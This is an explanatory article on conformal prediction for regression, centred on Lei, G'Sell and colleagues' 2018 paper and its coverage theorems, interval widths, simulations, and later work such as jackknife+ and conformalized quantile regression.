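# "Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression" (Lei, G'Sell, Rinaldo, Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2018)

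## What does the paper promise, and why does the promise hold?

Regression predicts a number, the response, from other measurements, the features. For example, it might predict the price of a house from its floor area and location. A fitted regression model returns one number for each new case and does not, by itself, show how far off that number may be. A prediction interval is a range, computed from past data, that is meant to contain the new case's response. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, 2018) shows how to put such an interval around the predictions of almost any regression method, with a coverage rate that holds at every sample size and for every distribution of the data.

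Jing Lei, Max G'Sell, Alessandro Rinaldo, Ryan Tibshirani and Larry Wasserman wrote the paper while in the statistics department at Carnegie Mellon University. It builds on conformal prediction, a technique they credit to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer. Its main example is high-dimensional regression, where there may be far more features than observations and analysts use methods such as the lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Most statistical theory for that setting dealt with the coefficients and required assumptions about the errors or the quality of the estimator, and very little of it dealt with prediction intervals.

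### The aim

Suppose an analyst has n past cases (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), where Xᵢ is a list of features and Yᵢ is the response. Lei and colleagues assume the cases are independent draws from one distribution P. They place no condition on P, so the average response can depend on the features in any way. The analyst then observes the features Xₙ₊₁ of a new case from the same distribution, but not its response Yₙ₊₁.

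The analyst chooses a miscoverage level α, the share of misses they will accept, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. The aim is a set C(Xₙ₊₁) for which

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this property marginal coverage. The probability averages over both the past data and the new case, so it describes how often the interval would contain the new response if we repeatedly drew a new data set and a new case and rebuilt the interval each time. Conditional coverage, a 90% rate at every feature value, would be a much stronger property.

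The inequality alone is easy to satisfy, since an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity does so at any α. A useful result therefore also needs an upper bound on coverage, which "Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression" gives.

### Why the obvious interval fails

An obvious way to build an interval, which Lei and colleagues call the naive method, is to fit a model µ̂ to the n cases, compute the residuals |Yᵢ − µ̂(Xᵢ)|, find the value that 90% of them do not exceed, and go that far above and below the new prediction. This works approximately in large samples if µ̂ is close to the true regression function, which usually requires a correct model or a well-chosen tuning parameter. Otherwise the interval can miss the new response at a rate far above α, because µ̂ was fitted to the n observed responses and not to the new one.

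The method fails completely when the model interpolates its data. For example, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points with distinct feature values. Every residual is then zero, so their 90% quantile is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. If the response has a continuous distribution given the features, this nominal 90% interval misses a new response with probability one.

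Training residuals also understate the error of less extreme models. One of the article's simulations has 500 observations and 490 independent, normally distributed features, with noise of standard deviation 1. For ordinary least squares, standard algebra gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.14 on the training data and about 7.4 on new cases. An interval built from the training residuals would be about fifty times too narrow.

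According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), the problem arises because the model has trained on the old cases but not on the new one, so their residuals are not comparable. Both procedures in the article make the residuals comparable, and both then rely on the same fact about ranks.

### The rank argument

Random numbers U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though these depend on one another. A series with an upward trend is not exchangeable, because its last value tends to be the largest.

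Assume first that no two of the numbers are equal, and let the rank of Uₙ₊₁ be its place when all n + 1 stand in increasing order. Exchangeability makes every place equally likely, so the rank is uniform on 1, 2, …, n + 1. Now set

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The probability that the rank is at most k is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

This gives a bound that the analyst can compute from the old values. The rank of Uₙ₊₁ is at most k exactly when at most k − 1 old values lie below it, which happens exactly when Uₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest old value. So the k-th smallest of the n old values is an upper bound for the new one with probability at least 1 − α. If k is n + 1, no old value is large enough to guarantee this probability, and the bound is infinite.

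Ties don't weaken the guarantee. If they are broken at random, the new value's rank is still uniform. Whenever that rank is at most k, at most k − 1 old values lie strictly below the new one, so the bound holds at least as often as it does without ties.

The rank argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Lei and colleagues state their theorems for independent draws, but they note that the argument needs only exchangeability. To apply it to regression, we need to compute the residuals in a way that makes the new case's residual exchangeable with the old ones.

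### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction does this by fitting the model to the old cases and the new one together. The new case's response is unknown, so the procedure tries candidate values one at a time. Algorithm 1 of the paper runs as follows.

1. Pick a candidate value y for the new response and add the provisional case (Xₙ₊₁, y) to the n real ones.
2. Fit the model to all n + 1 cases. Call the result µ̂_y.
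3. Compute the residual of every case under this fit, including |y − µ̂_y(Xₙ₊₁)| for the provisional one.
4. Rank the provisional case's residual among all n + 1. Keep y if the rank is at most k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and reject it otherwise.
5. Repeat for every other candidate. The values kept form the prediction set.

Coverage depends only on the fit at the true response, y = Yₙ₊₁, although the fits at other candidates also shape the set. When y equals Yₙ₊₁, the augmented data consist of n + 1 exchangeable cases and the fit treats them all alike, so their residuals are exchangeable too. By the rank argument, the procedure then keeps the true value with probability at least 1 − α.

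The fitting method must treat all the cases alike, which means it must ignore the order of the data. Least squares and the lasso both do this. The argument would fail for a method that gave the last case less weight than the rest. The new case is always last, so its residual would tend to be larger than the others, and the procedure would reject the true value too often.

Using the sample mean as the model keeps the example simple enough to work by hand. Suppose there are no features, the past responses are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and α is 0.4. Then n + 1 = 5, and the largest rank allowed is k = ⌈5 × 0.6⌉ = 3.

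| Candidate | Mean of all five | Residuals of 2, 4, 6, 8 | Candidate's residual | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.4 | 3.4, 1.4, 0.6, 2.6 | 1.6 | 3 of 5 | kept |
| 12 | 6.4 | 4.4, 2.4, 0.4, 1.6 | 5.6 | 5 of 5 | rejected |

Including the candidate 12 moves the mean towards it, from 5 to 6.4, but 12 still has the largest residual. Testing every candidate gives a prediction set from 2 to 8. Just above 8, the candidate's residual exceeds that of the observation 8, so the candidate's rank rises to 4 and the procedure rejects it. By symmetry, the same happens just below 2, where the candidate's residual exceeds that of the observation 2.

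The paper mainly uses the absolute residual as its conformity score, the number that measures how badly a case fits the rest of the data. The proof holds for any such score that does not depend on the order of the other cases. For example, the score can be an estimated probability density with its sign reversed, so that unusual cases score high.

As printed, Algorithm 1 computes the candidate's rank by counting every residual less than or equal to the candidate's own, so ties count against the candidate. Even the lower bound on coverage then requires that there be no ties. For example, when the interpolating model is refitted with the provisional case included, it passes through all n + 1 points, so every residual is zero and every candidate gets rank n + 1. At any α of at least 1/(n + 1), the procedure rejects every candidate and returns an empty set.

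Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by counting ties in the candidate's favour. They compute the share of the n + 1 cases whose score is at least as large as the candidate's, and keep the candidate if this share exceeds α. In the example above, the share is 3/5 for the candidate 7 and 1/5 for the candidate 12, so the decisions are the same under both rules. The share is a p-value for the hypothesis that the new case, with response y, belongs with the others, and the prediction set contains every y that the test does not reject. Under this rule, the interpolating model yields the whole real line, which contains the response but is useless as a prediction. With smooth data and ordinary models, ties are rare and the two rules are effectively equivalent.

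### Split conformal prediction

Refitting the model for every candidate takes a lot of computation. Split conformal prediction, also called inductive conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and needs only one fit. For an even number n of cases, Algorithm 2 has these steps.

1. Divide the n cases at random into two halves.
2. Fit the model µ̂ to one half.
3. Compute the absolute residuals |Yᵢ − µ̂(Xᵢ)| on the other half, the calibration half.
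4. Let d be the k-th smallest of these residuals, where now k = ⌈(n/2 + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
5. For any new feature value x, return the interval from µ̂(x) − d to µ̂(x) + d.

Here neither the calibration cases nor the new case took part in the fit, so their residuals are comparable. Once µ̂ has been fitted on the first half, the n/2 calibration residuals and the residual of the new case are n/2 + 1 exchangeable numbers, and the rank argument applies to them. The fitting method no longer has to ignore the order of its data, because the argument doesn't depend on how µ̂ was computed from the first half. An interpolating model causes no problem either, because its residuals are generally not zero on the calibration half, even though they are zero on the half it was fitted to.

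With 40 observations, 20 of them for calibration, and α = 0.1, k = ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19, so the half-width of the interval is the 19th smallest of the 20 calibration residuals. Without ties, the new residual falls at or below this value with probability 19/21, about 90.5%. Without the "+ 1" in the formula, the half-width would be the plain 90% quantile of the 20 residuals, which is the 18th smallest, and the probability would be 18/21, or 85.7%.

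The interval is infinite when the calibration set is too small. At the 90% level, 9 calibration residuals are just enough, because k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9 and the bound is the largest residual. With 8, k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth residual, so the interval is infinite. A finite bound would fall short of 90% here, because even the largest of 8 old residuals bounds the new one only 8 times in 9, or 88.9%. In general, a finite interval needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration points, which is 19 for a 95% interval and 99 for a 99% interval.

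The split need not be equal. Lei and colleagues note that a complicated model may benefit from using more of the data for fitting, though they use equal halves for simplicity. In the example, fitting on 30 observations and computing residuals on the other 10 would give k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the half-width would be the largest of only ten residuals.

### Theorems 1 and 2

The article's two coverage theorems put bounds on both sides. Theorem 1 concerns full conformal prediction. If the n past cases and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, then

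P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

and if the residuals also have a continuous joint distribution, which rules out ties, then

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Theorem 2 gives the same lower bound for split conformal prediction and, again assuming no ties, an upper bound of 1 − α + 2/(n + 2).

The proof of Theorem 2 holds the fitted model fixed. Let m = n/2 be the number of calibration cases. The interval contains Yₙ₊₁ exactly when the new residual is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration residual, with k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉. By the rank argument, this has probability at least k/(m + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Without ties, the probability equals k/(m + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1, so k < (m + 1)(1 − α) + 1, and the coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(m + 1) = 1 − α + 2/(n + 2). Both bounds hold for every fitted model, so they also hold on average over the first half of the data.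 Theorem 1 follows in the same way, with n in place of m and the refitted residuals at the true response in place of the calibration residuals.

Lei and colleagues attribute the lower bound on coverage to Vovk and call it a standard property of all conformal procedures. They added the upper bound, and Angelopoulos and colleagues credit them with it. In their proof of the split version, in the appendix to the preprint, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) undercount by one the ranks at which the interval misses. With 40 observations and α = 0.1, the interval misses at ranks 20 and 21, which is two out of 21, but their formula gives one out of 21, or 0.048. Their next step needs this number to be at least 0.052. The correct count of two meets that requirement, so the theorem still holds.

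The upper bound rules out intervals so wide that they cover nearly every new response. With 1,000 observations and α = 0.1, full conformal prediction covers the new response between 90% and 90.1% of the time, and split conformal prediction between 90% and 90.2%. The intervals can still be wide, because the bound limits only coverage. A poor model has large residuals, so its interval must be wide to reach even 90%.

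The simulations support this. In one, Lei and colleagues fitted a straight-line model to 100 observations with 10 features, although the true relation was curved and the noise had infinite variance. Over 50 repetitions, the nominal 90% intervals covered 91.5% of new responses with the full procedure and 89.8% with the split one.

### The number of model fits

Full conformal prediction fits the model once for every candidate value at every new case, so trying 100 candidates for each of 50 new cases takes 5,000 fits. Split conformal prediction fits the model only once, however many new cases there are, and then sorts the calibration residuals. When the model selects a few features out of many, as the lasso does, split conformal prediction can also save memory, because only the selected features are needed to compute those residuals.

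In the paper's timings with 500 observations and 490 features, the full procedure took over a thousand times as long as the split one when both used ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients towards zero.

For some models, such as linear regression with few features, an analyst can update the old fit for each new candidate instead of refitting from scratch. Lei and colleagues described efficient full conformal prediction for the lasso and other more complex methods as an open problem; the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues now has a section on a computational shortcut for the lasso. Where no shortcut exists, the analyst can test only a finite grid of candidates. This approximates the set in Theorem 1, which requires testing every real number.

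Split conformal prediction computes its interval directly from a formula, without a grid. But it fits the model to only half of the data, which tends to make the model less accurate and the intervals wider.

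## How wide are the intervals?

The width of a conformal interval depends on the base estimator, the regression method around which the interval is built. No procedure can guarantee short intervals for every distribution, since some responses are mostly noise. Lei and colleagues therefore compare their intervals with two ideal bands (a band is the set of intervals at all feature values) and work out what conditions the base estimator must meet for the widths to match.

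### Two ideal bands

The true regression function µ(x) is the average response at feature value x, and the noise is ε = Y − µ(X). The comparison assumes that the noise is independent of the features and that its density is symmetric about zero and never increases with distance from zero.

Someone who knew both µ and the distribution of the noise would use the band

µ(x) ± q_α,

where q_α is the value that |ε| exceeds with probability α. Lei and colleagues call this the "super oracle" band; the name "true-function band" is easier to keep apart from the next one. No band with the same marginal coverage has a shorter average length. For standard normal noise and α = 0.1, q_α is 1.645, so the width is 3.29.

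The other ideal band, the article's "oracle", belongs to someone who has only the analyst's fitted model µ̂ but knows exactly how its errors on new cases are distributed. This fitted-model band is

µ̂(x) ± q_{n,α},

where q_{n,α} is the value that |Y − µ̂(X)| exceeds with probability α.

Theorem 5 bounds the difference between the two half-widths. If the estimation error is not too large, then

|q_{n,α} − q_α| ≤ (M/2r) · E[(µ̂(X) − µ(X))²],

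where M limits how steeply the density of |ε| can change and r is a lower bound on that density near q_α. The error enters as a square because the noise is symmetric. When a prediction is slightly too high, the interval loses coverage at its lower end but gains nearly as much at its upper end. With standard normal noise, an interval of ±1.645 loses about 0.17 percentage points of coverage if its centre is off by 0.1, and 0.68 points if it is off by 0.2. Doubling the error quadruples the loss.

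### When conformal intervals approach the ideal

Theorems 6 to 9 show when the conformal intervals an analyst computes from a large sample come close to the ideal bands, which nobody can compute.

| Theorem | Procedure | Condition on the base estimator | Result as the sample grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Split | Stable | Width approaches that of the fitted-model band |
| 7 | Full | Stable, and insensitive to a single response | Width approaches that of the fitted-model band |
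| 8 | Split | Consistent | Band approaches the true-function band |
| 9 | Full | Consistent, and insensitive to a single response | Band approaches the true-function band |

As the sample grows, a stable estimator gets close to a fixed function, which may not be the true regression function µ. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation can approach the best-fitting line. Theorem 6 then implies that the split interval is about as narrow as a constant-width interval around that line can be, though a curved model would give a narrower one. If the estimator is consistent, its mean squared distance from µ shrinks to zero, so the interval has nearly the best position as well as nearly the best width.

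The full procedure needs the extra condition because it refits the model for every candidate response. If adding one response could change the fit a lot, the refitted model could move close to an extreme candidate and leave it with a small residual. Ridge regression meets the condition, and so does least squares when the features are not too strongly correlated.

For the lasso, the proofs require much stronger assumptions for the full procedure than for the split one. The split result assumes only that few features are relevant and that the correlations between features stay within a standard limit. The full result assumes conditions strong enough for the lasso to select exactly the right features. Even so, the full intervals are shorter than the split ones in most of the simulations.

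### The simulations

Lei and colleagues simulated three settings 50 times each, at a nominal level of 90%. Setting A has a linear relation, independent normal features and standard normal noise. Setting B is the earlier example with a curved relation and infinite-variance noise. Setting C has a linear relation, correlated features and heavy-tailed noise whose spread varies from case to case.

They fitted ordinary linear regression in all three and compared the conformal intervals with the textbook interval, which assumes a linear relation and normal noise of constant spread. With 100 observations and 10 features, the average lengths were as follows, with coverage in brackets.

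| Setting | Full | Split | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.53 (90.4%) | 3.84 (90.5%) | 3.48 (90.0%) |
| B | 6.59 (91.5%) | 7.38 (89.8%) | 8.71 (93.3%) |
| C | 20.6 (90.4%) | 24.9 (89.6%) | 33.9 (94.3%) |

In Setting A the classical assumptions are true, and the full interval is only 1% longer than the classical one. Both are close to the ideal length of 3.29. The split interval is longer because its model is fit to 50 observations instead of 100. In Settings B and C the classical assumptions fail, and the classical intervals are too wide.

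With 500 observations and 490 features, least squares has almost as many coefficients as data points. In Setting A the full intervals had an average length of 8.05 and covered 90.3% of new responses, while the classical intervals averaged 24.2 and covered only 86.7%. Lei and colleagues left out the split procedure here, because 250 observations cannot determine 490 coefficients.

Refitting probably does not explain the gap between 8.05 and 24.2. With the typical error of about 7.4 given earlier for this setting, an interval extending 4 either side of a least-squares prediction would contain the response only about 40% of the time. If the full procedure tested every real number, its interval would have to be roughly as wide as the classical one. In practice it tests a limited range of trial values, which truncates the interval where responses rarely fall. This reduces coverage only slightly.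 Lei (2017), in *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy*, puts the loss from searching only the range of the observed responses at no more than 2/(n + 1).

Ridge regression gave much shorter intervals on data of the same size. In Setting A, the full intervals averaged 3.35 in length and the split ones 3.38. The paper lists times of 167 for the full method and 0.155 for the split method, without giving a unit. In Settings B and C, the split intervals were slightly shorter than the full ones.

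The reported mean squared error for ridge regression, 1.009 for both procedures, looks too low for the setting as described. It is barely above the noise variance of 1, but by standard theory ridge regression's error in this setting cannot be much below 3.6 with 500 observations, or 6.7 with 250. The simulated responses probably depended on the features less than the description implies. If so, there was little signal for either procedure to fit, and their similar results are weak evidence about problems in which using only half of the data makes the fit much worse.

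Another experiment compared five base estimators, including the lasso and random forests, on 200 observations with either 20 or 2,000 features. Split conformal coverage stayed very close to 90% throughout, and interval length closely followed each model's error on new data. Lei and colleagues therefore suggest using the intervals to compare regression methods.

The article's comparisons use simulated data, and its ridge penalty was close to the best choice for Setting A, so these differences could be larger or smaller on other data. Unlike the coverage theorems, the results on width do not hold for every distribution.

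### Combining several splits

Split conformal prediction divides the data at random, so two analysts with the same data and model can get different intervals. To reduce this variation, Lei and colleagues considered dividing the data N times, building each interval at level 1 − α/N, and keeping only the values that lie in all N intervals. Each interval misses with probability at most α/N, so the probability that any of them misses is at most α.

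Taking the intersection shortens the result, but the stricter level lengthens each interval. Lei and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that the intersection is wider than a single split interval, with probability approaching one, if the base estimator is stable and the probability of an unusual fit shrinks faster than 1/n. A stable method gives nearly the same fit on every half of the data, so the N intervals almost coincide and intersecting them removes very little. With standard normal residuals and α = 0.1, the half-width is about 1.64 for one split, 1.96 for two and 2.58 for ten. At the same α, with 1,000 observations, using more than 50 splits makes every interval infinite. Lei and colleagues recommend a single split and call for better ways to combine several in their conclusion.

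Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk proposed in 2015, does not divide α. As *Stable Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) describes it, the analyst splits the data into K parts and uses each part once for calibration, with a model fitted to the rest. Every case then has a residual from a model that was not fitted to it, and with ten parts each model is fitted to 90% of the data.

In 2021 Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published a closely related method, CV+, which combines these residuals into one interval. For each past case, CV+ predicts the new response using the model fitted without that case's part of the data, then adds and subtracts that case's residual. The interval runs from a low quantile of the lower values to a high quantile of the upper ones.

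The guarantee is weaker than for a single split. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026), in *Approximating full conformal prediction*, credit the 2021 work with proving that cross-conformal prediction has coverage of at least 1 − 2α when each part holds one case. A nominal 90% set is therefore guaranteed only 80% coverage, although they expect coverage near 90% in practice.

### Letting the width vary

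A split conformal interval has the same width at every feature value, and the width of a full one usually varies very little. This is wasteful when some responses are much noisier than others. Lei and colleagues therefore also use a locally weighted residual,

|Yᵢ − µ̂(Xᵢ)| / ρ̂(Xᵢ),

where ρ̂(x) estimates the typical size of the error at x. In the split version, the analyst fits both µ̂ and ρ̂ to the first half of the data, ranks the weighted residuals on the calibration half to find d, and returns µ̂(x) ± ρ̂(x)d. The rank argument still applies, so the coverage guarantee is unchanged.

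The paper's example has 1,000 observations scattered around a sine curve, with noise that grows from left to right. On 5,000 new cases, the weighted intervals had an average length of 1.105 and covered 89.9% of responses, compared with 1.247 and 89.7% for the constant-width intervals. The constant-width intervals covered too often on the left and too rarely on the right, while the weighted intervals' coverage stayed near 90% throughout. Under the printed noise formula, a constant band 1.247 wide would cover only about 78% of responses, so the simulated noise was presumably smaller. The comparison is still valid because both sets of intervals come from the same data. When the noise is constant, weighting tends to lengthen the intervals slightly because ρ̂ adds estimation error.

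Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, trace local weighting to papers from 2008 and 2011 and identify a deeper weakness. The method estimates ρ̂ from residuals on the training half, and fitting the model has already made those residuals small. If a neural network nearly interpolates its training data, the residuals are close to zero and give little information about where the noise is large.

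Their alternative, conformalized quantile regression, estimates the two ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval it works as follows.

1. On the first half of the data, fit one model for the 5% quantile of the response given the features, and another for the 95% quantile. Call them q_lo and q_hi.
2. For each calibration case, compute the score max{q_lo(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ, Yᵢ − q_hi(Xᵢ)}. It is positive if the response lies outside the two quantiles and negative if it lies between them.
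3. Let Q be the k-th smallest score, with k as in split conformal prediction.
4. For a new feature value x, return the interval from q_lo(x) − Q to q_hi(x) + Q.

If the fitted quantiles at a new case are 10 and 20 and Q is 1.5, the interval runs from 8.5 to 21.5. If the quantile models set the quantiles too far apart, Q is negative and the interval shrinks. The rank argument again gives coverage of at least 1 − α, however poor the quantile models are.

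Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 data sets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 20 times. They rescaled the responses to make interval lengths comparable across data sets. Every method in the table had average coverage within half a percentage point of 90%.

| Average interval length | Random forests | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 2.24 | 2.16 |
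| Locally weighted | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.41 | 1.40 |

The new intervals were on average about 23% shorter than the locally weighted ones, and they beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 data sets. Without the calibration step, the neural network's quantiles had only 88.5% coverage. Sesia and Candès (2019) later proved in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that the method is also efficient in large samples under additional assumptions.

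### Making full conformal prediction faster

Lei solved the open problem of efficient full conformal prediction for the lasso in August 2017, before the article appeared in print. The algorithm starts from the lasso fit to the old cases. Adding the new case with its predicted value as the response leaves this fit unchanged, because the added residual is zero. As the candidate response moves away from that value, the coefficients change linearly until a feature enters or leaves the model, at a point given by a formula. The residuals also change linearly between these points, so the algorithm can solve for the exact candidates at which the rank of the new case's residual changes.

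In a test with 200 observations and 500 features, of which five mattered, the exact full intervals had an average length of 3.61, against 4.09 for split conformal prediction. Computing them took 7.8 seconds per data set, compared with 0.01 for the split procedure and 94 for full conformal prediction on a grid. The method also works for the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. It takes the penalty strength as given, so it does not apply when the analyst chooses the penalty afresh for every candidate.

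Following the exact path can be numerically unstable, and the number of steps can grow exponentially in the worst case, according to *Computing Full Conformal Prediction Set with Approximate Homotopy* (2019). A more general approach is to assume that the prediction set is a single interval and search for its two ends. This took the equivalent of at most about 30 model fits in the experiments in *Root-finding Approaches for Computing Conformal Prediction Set* (2021).

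Recent work still finds differences between the full and split procedures. *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025), which studies responses that lie between fixed limits, reports shorter intervals from the full procedure but much longer computing times. *Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) points out that a split prediction set can be arbitrarily more conservative than the full one. This is compatible with Theorems 6 and 7, which guarantee agreement between the two widths only for stable estimators in large samples. For kernel methods, which predict from a case's similarity to past cases, the 2026 paper offers an approximation that needs less computation and bounds how far it can be from the exact full set.

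Most fast approximations lose the coverage guarantee because they treat the new case differently from the old ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues correct this with a method they call a tournament. For each past case, they fit the model without it, then use the same approximation to add both that case and the new one. They compare the two cases' scores and keep a candidate value if the new case has the larger score in fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n comparisons. The resulting set covers the response with probability at least 1 − 2α for any exchangeable data. If the fitting method is stable, widening the set slightly brings the guarantee close to 1 − α. In general, the correction needs a separate fit for each past case, so it takes far more computation than split conformal prediction, which needs only one fit.

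## Which predictions does the coverage rate describe?

"90% coverage" can mean at least four things, and a procedure can have one kind without the others.

| Kind of coverage | What it describes |
|---|---|
| In-sample | The share of responses already in the data set that lie inside their intervals |
| Marginal | The chance of covering one new response, averaged over data sets and new cases |
| Conditional | The chance of covering a new response when the new case has particular features |
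| Training-conditional | The share of new responses that the intervals from one particular data set will cover |

Theorems 1 and 2 concern marginal coverage.

### Responses already in the data set

When a prediction band is plotted over the data used to build it, the share of points inside is a poor guide to its coverage of new responses. In the earlier example with 40 observations, the half-width is the 19th smallest of the 20 calibration residuals, so without ties the band contains exactly 19 of those 20 points, or 95%, whatever the model. It covers a new response with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. Among the 20 points used for fitting, the share depends on how closely the model fits them. A model that interpolates these points has no error on them, so its band contains all 20, however badly it predicts new responses.

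Theorem 3 concerns the calibration half. Let S be the share of calibration responses inside the split conformal band. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, for any ε > 0,

P(|S − (1 − α)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−cn(ε − 4/n)₊²),

where c is a positive constant and the subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero. (The preprint omits the minus sign in the exponent, which makes the bound useless.)

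Counting the calibration points inside the band gives a sharper result than the theorem. Without ties, the band contains exactly k = ⌈(n/2 + 1)(1 − α)⌉ of the n/2 calibration points, so S is fixed. It exceeds 1 − α by less than 4/n, so the probability in the theorem is zero whenever ε ≥ 4/n. For smaller ε, the theorem's bound equals 2, which is uninformative because a probability is at most 1.

The share of calibration points inside their intervals is slightly too high because each point's own residual helps set the half-width. An analyst could get valid intervals at the observed points by treating each point as new and rerunning the procedure on the other n − 1, but this multiplies the computing time by n. Lei and colleagues propose a faster method, rank-one-out split conformal prediction (Algorithm 4), which needs only two fits.

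1. Divide the data at random into two halves and fit one model to each.
2. Compute each case's residual using the model fitted to the other half.
3. For each case i, set aside its own residual and let dᵢ be the r-th smallest of the other residuals in its half, where r = ⌈(n/2)(1 − α)⌉.
4. Return the interval that extends dᵢ either side of the prediction used in step 2.

By the rank argument, each response lies in its interval with probability at least 1 − α. Theorem 10 bounds the share of all n responses that do so. This share is at least 1 − α − ε with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−cnε²). If there are no ties, it is also below 1 − α + 2/n + ε with the same probability.

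The share of points inside their intervals is again fixed when there are no ties. If a case's residual is among the r smallest in its half, setting it aside makes dᵢ the (r+1)-th smallest residual in that half, so the response is inside its interval. If the residual is larger than the r-th smallest, dᵢ is the r-th smallest and the response is outside. Exactly r points per half are therefore inside, or 18 out of 20 in the example. Ties can only add to this number, so the lower bound in Theorem 10 holds with certainty, without the ε. Because the construction guarantees this coverage, finding 90% of the points inside these intervals is a check of the software and gives no information about the model.

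### The jackknife and new responses

The jackknife is an older method that avoids splitting the data. In Algorithm 3, the analyst fits the model n times, leaving out one case each time and computing that case's residual. The half-width d is the ⌈n(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these residuals. The interval at x runs from µ̂(x) − d to µ̂(x) + d, where µ̂ is the model fitted to all n cases.

Lei and colleagues state that, by symmetry, this interval contains each response already in the data set with probability at least 1 − α, but that its coverage of new responses depends on conditions on the base estimator. The first claim also needs a condition, because the residuals come from the leave-one-out models while the interval is centred on the full model's prediction. It holds if including a case in the fit never increases that case's absolute residual, which is true of least squares and of ridge regression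 with a fixed penalty.

Without such conditions, the jackknife's coverage of new responses can be zero at any sample size of at least two, as Barber, Candès and colleagues prove in *Predictive Inference with the Jackknife+* (2021). Their counterexample is a method that is always less accurate with n cases than with n − 1. For instance, all responses might lie between −1 and 1, while the method predicts 0 when it has 99 cases and 10 when it has 100. With 100 cases, the leave-one-out residuals are at most 1, so the interval lies between 9 and 11 and misses every response, old or new.

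Practical methods are rarely so contrived, but Barber and colleagues also found very poor jackknife coverage for least squares when the number of observations was close to the number of features. In a milder example from the 2018 article, with 500 observations and 490 features, the jackknife covered 88.3%, 88.1% and 86.9% of new responses in Settings A, B and C, against a target of 90%. These figures are weak evidence by themselves, because their standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.8 percentage points. Full conformal prediction, which has a coverage guarantee, also fell below the target in Setting B, covering 88.2%.

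The jackknife+ changes the centre of the interval. It is CV+ with one case in each part. Each past case gives a lower and an upper value, found by taking the prediction for the new case from the model fitted without that past case, then subtracting and adding the past case's residual. The interval runs from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of the n lower values to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the n upper values, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the example above, every leave-one-out model predicts 0, so centring the jackknife+ interval on 0 removes the problem.

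For exchangeable data and any fitting method that ignores their order, the jackknife+ has the same 1 − 2α guarantee as cross-conformal prediction with one case in each part. Barber and colleagues show that no proof could remove the factor of 2, by constructing a case in which coverage is at most

1 − 2α + 6√(log n / n).

At α = 0.1, this bound falls below 90% only with more than about 38,000 cases, but they note that a more careful construction would reduce the constant 6. A wider variant, the jackknife-minmax, starts from the smallest and largest leave-one-out predictions. It restores the 1 − α guarantee but is generally too conservative in practice.

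### New cases with given features

Marginal coverage allows errors to concentrate in one group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. Even with 95% marginal coverage, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total and the ranges are right for everyone else.

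No distribution-free procedure can guarantee coverage at every feature value and still give useful intervals. Vovk (2012) proved this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, using ideas from Lei and Wasserman, who published their own version in a journal in 2014. Suppose a procedure has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution and almost every feature value. Then, at almost every individual value with probability zero, its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. Every exact value of a continuous feature, such as weight, has probability zero.

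The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the procedure returned sets of limited length too often in some region of feature values. Some part of this region is so small that the data will almost certainly contain no case from it. For example, if a part has probability one in a million, 99.9% of data sets of 1,000 cases will contain no case from it. Now suppose the distribution changes in that part only, and the responses there are spread so widely that a set of limited length contains almost none of them. Nearly every sample looks the same as before, so the procedure still returns sets of limited length there, and these now miss the response too often.

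The result does not apply to feature values that recur, such as blood groups. For these values, the analyst can calibrate using only past cases with the same value.

A weaker aim is coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. An analyst can achieve this by lowering the marginal miscoverage level to αδ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this requires 99.5% intervals. Even if all the misses fell in one group containing 10% of the population, that group's miss rate would be at most 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, when the features are continuous, no procedure with this guarantee can give meaningfully shorter intervals on average. For normal noise of constant spread, the half-width must rise from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations, which makes the intervals 43% longer.

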